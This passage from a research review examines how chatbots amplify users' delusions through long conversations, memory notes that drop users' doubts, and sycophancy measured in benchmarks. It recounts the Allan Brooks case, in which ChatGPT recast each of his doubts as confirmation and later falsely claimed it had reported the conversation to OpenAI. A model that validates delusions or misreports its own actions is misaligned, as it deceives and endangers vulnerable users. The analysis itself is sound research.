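Safety behavior may also weaken because models tend toward particular end points, which long conversations give them time to reach. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic so that replies about different subjects could be compared.

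Debates between copies of the same model started out similar across models, but each model's debates ended in a separate region. Each region was farther from the nearest other region than its own end points typically were from each other. The regions also appeared when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system tends to move toward from many starting points.

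Some attractors are strange but not necessarily harmful. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages, which Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. This would be the same kind of loop as bidirectional belief amplification, with a model in the user's place.

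When different models debated each other, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners toward its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, whereas GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. The study is good evidence that models have tendencies of their own, which could help explain why similar themes recur across users. It can't show how strongly those tendencies affect a conversation with a person, who might be more stubborn than either model and is also influenced by things outside the conversation, such as work, hunger and friends.

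### When a longer conversation is safer

The clearest counter-evidence comes from models that played a character from the start. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. At ten points in the dialogues, they gave the models a standard set of safe and unsafe requests.

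Models playing characters initially complied with more unsafe requests than they did without a role. As the dialogues went on, they refused more often and approached the refusal rate of the models without a role. When a user asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, gave a suggestion at the beginning but flatly refused after 102 rounds. The characters' way of speaking, personality scores and knowledge of their own backgrounds also faded. The role instructions stayed in context throughout, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation diluted them.

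If dilution is the right explanation, it can make a chatbot safer or less safe, depending on the instructions being diluted. A developer's instruction to watch for signs of crisis would lose influence, but so would an instruction to play a devoted companion. In both cases, the model would fall back on the behavior its training made most likely.

In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, models playing characters drifted back toward the ordinary assistant, whereas Lu and colleagues' models moved away from it. The subject of the conversation explains part of the difference. The characters faded faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they asked about the character's life, and practical requests also kept Lu and colleagues' models close to the ordinary assistant. But even the dialogues about the character's life led back toward the ordinary assistant.

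User behavior may explain the rest. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used prepared questions that did not depend on the model's answers. A user in a spiral keeps responding to the character, calls it by name and objects when it sounds like a machine, as the simulated user did when Qwen hedged about consciousness. Such a user repeats the role in every message, so it has little chance to fade. An experiment could test this by running the same 100 rounds with users who reinforce the character and users who ignore it.

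### Length as a cause and as a symptom

People in a spiral also talk for longer, so long conversations would contain more delusional replies even if chatbots behaved the same throughout. In the 19 chat histories, longer conversations could therefore lead to talk of romance or sentience, or such talk could make conversations longer, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge.

When researchers replay a conversation, they choose how much of it the model receives, so the increases in DelusionEval can't come only from troubled people writing more. They could still come from the content of the added messages rather than their number. Ding and colleagues separated the two in coding sessions by adding filler text, and found that length without content had little effect. A similar test for delusions would place the same suicidal message after 350 messages of the user's delusional conversation, after 350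 messages of the same user's chats about recipes, and after filler. If the recipe chats weakened the model's reply as much as the delusional conversation did, length itself would be the cause.

Lu and colleagues found another reason to doubt that length is the main cause. The content of the user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis, accounting for 53 to 77% of the variation. It predicted only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the newest message and much less on its earlier position. A model would then seem to drift over 15 turns because the user's messages were becoming more intimate, and it might reply in much the same way if the last message came first. But the user's messages also respond to earlier replies, so a chatbot that encouraged intimacy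 at turn 3 could help prompt the message that moves it at turn 12.

Results for GPT-5.4 suggest that a conversation's content and its length both contribute to delusional replies. The model wrote such replies in about 16% of cases when it saw no more than 20 messages from a conversation that had already gone wrong. Each further 100 messages added about 4 percentage points, so most of the problem was present in the short excerpt and a longer history made it moderately worse. These figures describe one model, so they can't show how much length matters for others.

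All these tests fix the user's messages in advance or have a model write them, so they cover only the chatbot's half of the premise. After nine hours of writing, a user may be exhausted, be more attached to the chatbot, and give each reply more weight than at the start. In the small model, that would raise reinforcement (b).

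## What memory and personalization carry into later conversations

The fourth premise also holds that the effect can carry over between conversations, which a product can make easier by storing notes about the user. Most studies so far can't show what happens when such notes exist, because they treated each conversation separately or, like the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, used chatbots without memory.

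### Five ways to carry a conversation over

"Memory" covers several mechanisms, which differ in what reaches the model later and in who chose the words.

| Form | What the model receives in a later chat | Who worded it |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat history | Every earlier message, as long as they all fit | The user and the chatbot, at the time |
| Saved facts | Short separate statements about the user | Usually the model |
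| Summarized profile | One summary of many chats, which the system keeps updating | The model |
| Retrieval of old chats | Passages that a search matches to the new message | The user and the chatbot, at the time |
| Custom instructions | Standing directions on what to know and how to reply | The user |

A full history contains the man's original wording, "may have found", and so does a retrieved passage if the search returns his first message. Saved facts and profiles often contain none of his own words. Personalization means adapting replies to what a system knows or infers about a user, and it can draw on any of the five.

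OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories and custom instructions as sources for ChatGPT's replies, along with stored files and connected apps such as Gmail on some plans. ChatGPT searches the history only when earlier details seem likely to help. The older version of the feature keeps a list of separate items, and the newer one continually updates a broader summary. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026) reports that OpenAI began offering the newer version to paying users in the United States in June 2026, partly because saved memories had gone stale or contradicted one another.

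Users can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit things ChatGPT still draws on, and that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* (2026) gives OpenAI's own measurements of the new system. In a year, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. A system could improve on all three measures while dropping words like "may" and "seems to" that users wrote to express uncertainty.

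Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also carry information about users between chats. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that ChatGPT may write notes after any message, while Claude writes them at the end of a session. People who have extracted these products' hidden instructions found that the notes usually go into the model's context at the start of each new conversation. These details are as of 2025. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that some products also use data from outside chats. Gemini can use a person's web search history, and the Meta AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram.

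### From "may have found" to "discovered"

Suppose the man with the prime numbers uses a chatbot that saves facts about him. After his first message, a careful system might save "User thinks he may have found a repeating pattern in the primes." By his fifth message, he says he discovered the pattern and that it could matter for encryption, so the system updates the note to "User discovered a pattern in the primes that could matter for encryption."

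The update accurately reflects the man's latest messages, and a memory system is supposed to keep the latest information. But the note no longer includes his doubt. It also credits him with the word "discovered" and the link to encryption, though both came from the chatbot, and it doesn't mention that nobody has checked the claim.

A few days later he opens a new chat and asks for ideas for a free weekend. He hasn't mentioned his discovery in this chat, but the chatbot suggests writing it up, since it could matter for encryption. He may well take this as a fresh opinion from a source that has thought about his work, although it repeats his own earlier message. A naive user like those Chandra and colleagues simulated would count it as new evidence. If he then writes "Yes, my discovery", that is another reason for the system to keep the note.

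The same note could also prompt a correction. A chatbot that finds "discovered a pattern in the primes" in its context could ask whether he checked if mathematicians already knew about it. The memory gives the model a subject, but how the model responds to it depends on its other tendencies.

The small model of belief strength shows why even a weak note could matter. A note that is always in the context pushes the chatbot toward the belief whatever the user writes, which adds a constant m to the chatbot's equation:

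next c = d·c + e·u + m

If the loop is too weak to escalate, the user's expressed belief no longer fades to nothing. It settles at

u = b·m ÷ ((1 − a)(1 − d) − b·e)

With the earlier values (a = 0.6, b = 0.2, d = 0.5, e = 0.8) and a slight push of 0.1, the belief settles at 0.5. Without the note, it would fade by about 5% a step. The effect depends heavily on b, which is how much the replies sway the user. If b is 0.1, the belief settles at only 0.08. The model also assumes that the note influences every reply, whereas ChatGPT uses stored details only some of the time.

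### Evidence that notes lose doubt

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested whether stored notes change a user's claim. They studied personal agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks and writes notes for its own later use. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a questionable claim in a five-message chat, then asked three neutral questions in a new chat. The researchers erased the first chat before the second, so only notes the agent had chosen to write could carry the claim over. They ran the tasks with 16 models on two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

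In one task, the user said that throwing belongings away is wrong and that people should catalog everything under a method called Sentimental Archiving, with "I think" before each part. The agent saved this as the user's preferred method. In a new chat, the user asked for a short guide for clients with cluttered rooms and didn't mention the method. In the guide, the agent told clients to catalog every item under Sentimental Archiving.

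In 38.8% of the runs that Mao and colleagues annotated, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, as a stable preference, a background fact or a reusable procedure. In 25.0%, the agent's note stated the claim without its source. This is direct evidence of the kind of change in the prime-number example, but the 38.8% includes milder errors, such as recording a passing opinion as a lasting preference, which is less serious than turning "may have found" into "discovered". The claims were also opinions and habits, not delusions.

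Doubt can disappear from memory even when the agent rewrites nothing, because phrasing affects which claims it saves. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims phrased as personal opinions and 74% of the same claims phrased as notes the user had written down. OpenClaw saved 7% of the opinions and 77% of the claims phrased as procedures for future tasks. Such a system would probably not save the man's tentative first message but probably would save "Remember that I discovered this", so its memory would contain only his most confident version.

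Saved claims affected later answers. Mao and colleagues had another model score the answers in the new chat for signs such as siding with the claim or treating it as fact. The average failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. Since the agents decided what to save, part of that gap might come from claims that a model was inclined to accept anyway. The gap was still 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task and 25.3 points within the same pairing of model and program, so most of it doesn't come from differences between tasks or models.

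Newer models failed much less often overall. On Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 71% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four developers, a saved claim still raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%. As models become less agreeable within a chat, a larger share of the remaining failures comes from what they save to memory.

Telling the agent that the claim was wrong helped little in tests with one model, MiniMax-M3, on Hermes-Agent. Failures on questions in the claim's own domain fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, and to 27.8% when the agent had instructions to treat every note as unverified. If the man's friend shows him the eight remainders and he types "Never mind, it's well known", the saved discovery might still turn up in his next chat.

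### Thirty-eight students and their own chat histories

In the most detailed study of real users' context, by Jain and colleagues, 38 American college students spent two weeks taking questions they would normally ask a chatbot to a website running GPT-4.1 Mini. Each student had one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 queries spread over 10 days. By the end, the conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens and covered topics from coursework and recipes to emotional well-being.

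The researchers then used these conversations as context for questions the students had never asked. They took 10 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, all from posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They rewrote each post as something any student might ask, ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" Five models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile that a model had condensed from it. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

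| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's conversation (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A profile raised Gemini's rate from less than a third of replies to about three quarters. On three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it was condensed from.

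This doesn't show that the stored facts made the difference, because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply and the conversation came without one. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. It also didn't matter how accurately a model could describe a student's personality, which would be odd if the models were using what they knew about each student to please that student.

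Some models became more agreeable even when the context had nothing to do with the user. For comparison, the researchers filled the context with conversations that ChatGPT had generated on factual and writing tasks, matched in length to each student's own. This raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, the students' real conversations had a similar effect. The figures for Llama are the least reliable, because some contexts made it produce gibberish and the researchers excluded 55% of the generated contexts and 38% of the students' own.

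In a second test, two of the models explained policies on ten political topics, and students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a 4-point scale. Context alone made no significant difference. But students rated explanations 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their views when the model could infer those views very accurately than when it couldn't infer them at all. So knowledge about the user affected how models framed a subject, but not how they judged the user's conduct. The man's case involves both, since the chatbot describes the mathematics and judges his achievement.

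The participants were students using a chatbot for everyday tasks. The study didn't test commercial memory features, because developers don't offer them through the interface researchers use. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, didn't change significantly, so the increases may not apply to current products.

### Benchmarks for memory

Other researchers control what a model remembers by writing the notes themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues built 200 test items that each pair about ten notes on a fictional user with a question that has an objective answer. A reply failed if it shifted toward the user's stored beliefs or self-image. The median failure rate across 18 models was about 97%. In another 200 items, a reply failed if it used notes from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the median failure rate was 53%.

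The researchers used a search program that kept the combinations of notes and questions most likely to make models fail, so the 97% figure doesn't estimate how often memory distorts ordinary answers. They also asked each question three times and counted the item as failed if any reply was bad. GPT-5.2, the best model, failed 59% of the sycophancy items, which would mean about a 26% chance of failure per reply if the three replies were independent. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the notes, which shows that the notes matter. Items that invited the model to confirm the user's self-image had the highest failure rate.

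One of the five tasks in *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on factual questions, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space, after the user has mentioned a false belief about the subject in an earlier conversation. The paper compared seven memory systems, each with two models, and all seven lowered accuracy for both models. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the questions correctly and sided with the user's false belief on 19%. With memory, it answered 56 to 63% correctly and sided with the false belief on 32 to 43%.

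*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for over-personalization with 1,700 questions about 20 users. Adding memory lowered six models' scores by 26 to 61%. About half of the questions test whether replies repeat themselves, so the overall drop does not mainly reflect agreement with users. But memory lowered GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false facts related to the user's interests from 81 to between 38 and 44. It also made the model more willing to confirm things that the user falsely claimed to have told it earlier. A person who writes "You remember that I predicted the earthquake" could therefore get a yes even if the system's notes contain no such prediction.

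For three of the memory systems that Xiang and colleagues tested with the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 61 to 62% of errors came after the system had found the relevant memory, so missing information was often not the cause. Hu and colleagues looked inside the models and found that they gave stored notes more than twice as much weight per word as the user's question. Hu and colleagues also found that systems that summarize conversations or build a profile of the user did worse than simple retrieval of old passages. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' finding that a condensed profile affected most models more than the full conversation did.

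A model can also answer wrongly when it has both old and new notes about a user. When a user had changed a preference, one memory system retrieved both the old and the new version in nearly 99% of cases, yet Qwen3-8B answered correctly only 24% of the time. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy on average with every system on which Xiang and colleagues tried it.

Filtering the notes reduces sycophancy but can also remove notes the model needs. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing a note to the model only if it closely resembled the question. The strictest filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures from 20% to 97% on items where the model needed a note to answer well. Any filter based on resemblance would also pass the man's note as soon as he asked about primes. Instructing the model to sort notes by relevance and not to treat the user's opinions as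 fact gave a better balance.

### Advisor or companion

Knowing more about a user doesn't always make a model more likely to agree with them. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models with and without a short invented description of the user, including details such as age, education and personality. They measured warmth separately from independence, which they define as resistance to adopting the user's beliefs. Personalized replies were consistently warmer and more deferential in tone.

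The description of the user affected models' independence differently depending on their role. It made models more likely to question how a user had framed a problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position when debating the user as an equal. In ten-round debates, which the researchers ran with only one model, the model abandoned its position more often when the user's arguments drew on personal experience than when they were generic.

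Kelley and Riedl also used posts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues had drawn on. On these posts, the descriptions made replies warmer but didn't change whether models held the user responsible, whereas Jain and colleagues' memory profiles made several models much more lenient. One likely reason is that Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl gave them a description with no guidance on how to use it. Another is that a profile from two weeks of someone's conversations contains more than a list of traits. Together, the studies suggest that how developers tell a model to use its memory matters at least as much as whether it has one.

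Someone who asks a chatbot once about a rash is using it as an advisor. Someone who has spent weeks developing a theory with a chatbot, or who regards it as a friend, is treating it more like a peer, the role in which personalization weakened independence in the experiment. But the experiment used descriptions of strangers with random traits, and nobody had built a relationship with the model.

### Agreement is not delusion

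All of these experiments measure what a model writes, not whether a person believes something more firmly because a chatbot remembered it, and none involves a delusion. They support the part of the fourth premise that concerns the chatbot, since a claim can outlast the conversation that produced it and come back in a more confident form. The main evidence about users is still the three-week study without memory.

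Researchers could close part of the gap with the 19 donated chat histories, which average about 250 conversations per person. They could have a memory system write notes from the early conversations, open a new chat with an ordinary request, and check whether the reply brings up the delusional story and treats it as fact. Comparing replies written with no notes, with the system's own notes, and with notes that preserve the user's doubts and the source of each claim would show how much the system's rewriting contributes.

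The other part needs human participants. A version of the three-week study could randomly assign half of them to a chatbot with memory and have each participant keep returning to one idea of their own, such as a business plan or a theory about history. Researchers could measure how sure participants are of the idea and whether they give it up when they see good evidence against it. The last measure comes closest to what defines a delusion, which is holding a belief despite such evidence.

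Records of real cases may not show whether memory played a role. ChatGPT can list some of the sources behind a personalized reply, but OpenAI notes that the list may be incomplete and doesn't appear when someone shares a conversation through a link. In the food receipt case described earlier, ChatGPT could have drawn the personal details from the same chat or from stored memory, and the transcript alone wouldn't show which. Investigators would also need the stored notes and the dates the system wrote them.

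### Memory as a safeguard

Memory might also help a chatbot notice that someone is getting worse. A message like "I haven't slept because I'm close to finishing the proof" is unremarkable alone, but worrying after two weeks of similar messages and a growing fear of being watched. The models that recognized signs of illness early in the 30-day script by Sterna and colleagues had all the previous days' messages in the same conversation. If a user opened a new chat each day, a product without memory would have access only to that day's message.

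According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may use limited safety-relevant context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even when users have turned Memory off or are in temporary chats, which don't create memories. The page distinguishes this from personalization, but it doesn't define a high-risk situation or explain what ChatGPT then does differently. A gradually strengthening delusion may not look high-risk until late, because each message is only slightly odder than the last.

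The notes that work best for personalization may be poor at tracking how a user's certainty changes. If the system replaces "thinks he may have found a pattern" with "discovered a pattern", it erases the evidence that he has become more certain. A dated record of his own words would preserve both his initial doubt and the change. A developer could also store a measure of the trend and leave his story out. The score that Shimgekar and colleagues added to their chatbots' prompts is one candidate, but developers would need to test it on real users first.

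Jain and colleagues propose a check that needs no long-term record. A system could generate a second reply to the same question without any context and compare the two. If the reply with memory congratulates the man on his discovery and the one without it explains the eight remainders, the stored story is affecting the answer. The comparison would fail when the question itself contains the false claim, since both replies might then accept it.

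A safeguard that works across chats can also harm some of the people it is meant to protect. Someone who already fears surveillance could read on the help page that ChatGPT may use context about them even when Memory is off, and take that as proof that they are being watched.

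## How a shared story resists correction, and what ends it

The fifth premise is that nothing outside the loop corrects the belief. Stanford HAI's article on delusional spirals similarly attributes their growth partly to the absence of the pushback a friend or therapist would give. But some people in a spiral do get pushback. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who reported losing touch with shared reality after harmful chatbot use. They describe interviewees rejecting the concerns of relatives and others around them. The premise is more plausible if it also covers corrections that arrive but have no effect.

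### Lock-in

Lock-in is the state in which a shared story persists and absorbs objections instead of yielding to them. A belief can also persist because nobody questions it, and the two states look the same until someone objects. The man with the prime numbers might believe in his discovery for a year without mentioning it to anyone, then drop it in minutes when a friend shows him the eight remainders. If he were locked in, he might decide that his friend was jealous, and the friend's doubt would become part of the story.

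Bayes' rule shows how an objection can strengthen a belief. Suppose the man is 80% sure of his discovery, which means odds of 4 to 1. If he thinks friends are three times as likely to object to a false discovery as to a real one, an objection cuts his odds to 4 to 3 and his confidence to 57%. Now suppose the chatbot has told him that people always dismiss pioneers, so he expects an objection whether or not the discovery is real. An objection then leaves his confidence at 80%. If he thinks friends object to 90% of real discoveries and 60% of false ones, an objection raises his confidence to 86%.

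By the same reasoning, approval would have to lower his confidence. Friends would then accept 10% of real discoveries and 40% of false ones, so a friend's approval should lower it to 50%. Someone who counts both objections and approval as support is no longer using either as evidence.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, the Canadian who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, left an unusually complete record of this process. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the New York Times analyzed his conversation with ChatGPT, and that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied all of it. The *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) in Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI reproduces dated extracts. They are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but his lawyers chose them, and the surrounding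 commentary is allegation.

Brooks had used ChatGPT for about two years for emails, recipes and similar tasks. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms and got an ordinary definition. The first unusual idea came from Brooks, who remarked that current mathematical methods seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. The conversation led to a theory that numbers can "emerge" over time, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics". ChatGPT also told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages.

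Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, according to his lawyers. The table paraphrases ChatGPT's responses to three of his doubts and to the silence of the agencies he had warned.

| Reason for doubt | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|
| Brooks wondered whether he sounded crazy or delusional | His questions made people uncomfortable because most people learn not to question foundations |
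| On May 13 he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop | He had already cracked 1024-bit encryption keys, and his struggle proved that the work was real |
| On May 19 he reported that his brother thought he was manic | His brother had missed the whole process and couldn't see what Brooks had seen |
| Security agencies didn't answer his warnings | The discoveries were serious, and at least one agency was probably watching him |

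The agencies included the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. ChatGPT had helped Brooks write to them and suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. ChatGPT presented the agencies' silence as confirmation, and a reply would presumably have counted as confirmation too. By the arithmetic above, silence and a reply can't both confirm the same claim.

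Brooks's lawyers describe this as manipulation by a product designed to keep him engaged. The extracts don't settle whether it was, because a model that was only continuing the story in its context could have written the same replies. They also don't show how sure Brooks was. Someone who asks for reassurance 50 times may never have been fully convinced, or may have been convinced and frightened. His lawyers say he used the product for over 300 hours in 21 days. That is more than 14 hours a day, so the figure may include time when he wasn't actively chatting.

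Adler also ran ChatGPT's replies through classifiers that, according to Futurism, OpenAI had developed and released in research with MIT. In one conversation with more than 200 replies, the classifiers flagged 83% of them for over-validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that Brooks was unique. The rates varied between conversations, and detecting agreement doesn't establish whether it was deserved. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI had tools that could have flagged the conversation while it was happening.

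### Why the objections had no effect

A private vocabulary makes a story hard to check. If no mathematician has heard of chronoarithmics, none has refuted it, and the absence of criticism can look like a sign that the idea is new. A friend who wants to object must first learn the terms from the person who believes in them. The extracts show that ChatGPT supplied the name, but the claim that the name protected the belief is an inference.

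ChatGPT also used claims from the conversation as evidence for one another, a tendency that Mehta and colleagues' self-consistency estimates describe in aggregate. When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT reported that its simulations had worked, and in its May 13 reply it listed the cracked keys among his achievements. Disputing the newest claim would have left the earlier ones unchallenged. ChatGPT also argued in the May 13 reply that Brooks wouldn't be fixing syntax errors if it were only telling stories, but a program can run without errors and still not break any encryption.

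ChatGPT also treated Brooks's caution as evidence. In the reply about his brother, it argued that Brooks couldn't be deluded because he kept questioning himself and had asked for peer review, though none had taken place. It didn't tell him to break off contact, and it offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother, but it added that he didn't need his brother to believe him. According to his lawyers, Brooks was by then withdrawing from his family and forgetting to eat.

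Augustin and colleagues cite a more extreme example from the food receipt case. After the user switched off a shared printer and his mother got angry, the chatbot reportedly called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". Anything she said against the story could then have looked like part of the plot. Augustin and colleagues also point out that people eventually get tired or irritated and end a conversation, whereas a chatbot can keep exploring an idea indefinitely. If a brother briefly objects to the story, the user can spend hours afterward getting answers to his objection from the chatbot.

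### How Brooks stopped believing

Accounts differ on how the agencies' silence affected Brooks. According to Michigan Public (2026), his certainty began to weaken when nobody responded, while his lawyers write that he became more worried and paranoid. Both could be true, since a person can become less sure of a discovery and more afraid of its consequences.

He then described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". When he confronted ChatGPT, it defended the story at first and gave it up only after a long exchange.

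Gemini's answer came from a different model, without the three weeks of history that Brooks shared with ChatGPT. Brooks also had to explain the theory from the beginning, and he was already in doubt. The lack of history probably mattered more than the choice of model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote delusional replies when it had to continue other people's spirals in DelusionEval. Augustin and colleagues also cite a press report of a possible AI-associated delusion in a Gemini user who believed the chatbot was his romantic partner. Researchers could separate the effects of model and history by giving Brooks's question to ChatGPT in an empty chat and his whole conversation to Gemini.

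ChatGPT wrote in its retraction that the conversation "became a feedback loop", but this is weak evidence of bidirectional amplification. Brooks had changed his mind and was pressing for an admission, so by retracting, ChatGPT was still agreeing with him. ChatGPT then told him repeatedly that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. It had no such ability, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler, who had worked there for four years and still found the claim convincing enough to check.

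Brooks gave up his belief after seeing a second chatbot's estimate, so by the strict definition it was not a delusion by then, though it may have been one a week earlier. Losing the belief was also dangerous. Brooks told Michigan Public about his shame and suicidal thoughts, and he has since started therapy.

### Five ways out

Each way out of a spiral interrupts a different part of the loop, and the rest of the loop can bring the story back.

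| Way out | What it interrupts | What can restore the story |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh chat | The effect of earlier messages on the chatbot's replies | Stored memory, or the user telling the story again |
| A second model | Reliance on one chatbot's opinion | A one-sided description, or pressing until the model agrees |
| Another person | Isolation | The chatbot's explanation of why that person objects |
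| A retraction | The agreement that supports the user's confidence | A later reply that returns to the story |
| Time away | The whole exchange | The user's own conviction, or a continuing illness |

Adler recommends that companies nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. A new chat removes the chatbot's earlier replies, but the user is still just as entrenched. One of Yang and colleagues' interviewees tried to get the chatbot to help analyze the spiral. If this was done in the original chat, the model would be working from a context full of the story it was supposed to assess.

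Relatives and friends often don't know how to respond. A man called David told 404 Media that his friend Michael treated ChatGPT's claims as obvious, and he compared talking to Michael to talking to a cult member. An expert interviewed for University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* worries most about lonely young people whose only friend seems to be the chatbot. Other people can't question a belief they don't know about. A stranger's story may persuade someone who dismisses a relative's objections, because he can read about another person's false discovery without having to defend his own. Michigan Public describes a user named James who was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across Brooks's account.

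An accurate retraction can still fail, because users who believe the chatbot has a hidden mind may think someone forced it to recant. Brosnahan and Lipińska expect such users to dismiss ordinary disclaimers for the same reason. Taking the chatbot away can also become part of the story. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, who reportedly came to believe that he had contacted a conscious being inside OpenAI's software and that the company had killed it. ChatGPT first seemed to encourage his anger and later urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

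Taking time away from the chatbot is the nearest equivalent to separating the partners in a folie à deux, and its effect is just as hard to isolate. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Anthony Tan describes how his delusions receded in the hospital and were gone within a week, after he started sleeping again and took medication. Rest, drugs and the absence of a chatbot could each have helped. Computer glitches later gave him flashbacks to his belief that he was living in a simulation. Some users won't take time away, including one of Yang and colleagues' interviewees, who refused to stop using chatbots because they made work so productive.

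These accounts come mostly from people who got out of a spiral. People still in one have no exit to describe and little reason to volunteer for a study of harm, so nobody knows how often each way out fails.

### Why flat contradiction often fails

Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. They cite a 2016 article by Kyle Arnold and Julia Vakhrusheva, *Resist the negation reflex*, on how therapists can avoid provoking reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be dictating what to do or think. A patient who hears "That isn't true" may stop weighing the evidence and start defending their right to decide for themselves. The patient may also conclude that the therapist doesn't understand, and say less next time.

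Lock-in also makes a shared story harder to correct, because if the story already includes outsiders denying it, a denial adds no new information. Even when no delusion is involved, a chatbot can lose credibility by doubting someone, as happened in Rathje and colleagues' gun control experiments.

People without a fixed belief often respond to contrary evidence, as most participants did in Batista and Griffiths' number game. Gemini's blunt contradiction helped Brooks, but he had asked for its assessment while in doubt. The same words might have had no effect on someone who hadn't asked.

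A good reply would therefore suggest a check that doesn't depend on anyone's authority, without endorsing the story or attacking the person. When Brooks asked whether he was in a role-playing loop, ChatGPT could have answered that he might be, since nobody outside the conversation had tested the work, and suggested that he try to break a 1024-bit key made by a stranger. Breaking such a key means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number, so an ordinary calculator program can quickly confirm a correct answer without anyone having to trust the chatbot or the brother.

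When Brooks wrote about his brother, a chatbot would have done better to ask what his brother had noticed and how much Brooks had slept, and to suggest that the two of them see a doctor. Proposing another mathematical test might have kept Brooks up for another night.

Gentle replies also carry a risk, because a reply that takes no position lets the user carry on undisturbed. Arnold and Vakhrusheva's advice also concerns psychotherapy, where the therapist knows the patient and can wait for a better moment, while a chatbot may have only its next reply in which to correct the user. No experiment has yet compared gentle and blunt corrections from a chatbot in people with delusions.

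### Recovering from a bad reply

Mehta and colleagues argue that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids writing one. Chatbots send billions of messages a week, so some harmful replies are inevitable. If a chatbot had an independent 1% chance of endorsing a delusion in each reply, it would have an 87% chance of doing so at least once in a 200-reply conversation.

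The usual tests measure only part of this ability. Suppose two chatbots each have a 1% chance of endorsing a delusion when their previous reply was sound. After a reply that endorses one, chatbot A does so again 90% of the time and chatbot B 20% of the time. A test that scores only the first answer in a new chat would give both the same score. Over a long conversation, about 9% of A's replies would endorse a delusion, in runs averaging ten replies. About 1% of B's replies would, and most runs would be a single reply.

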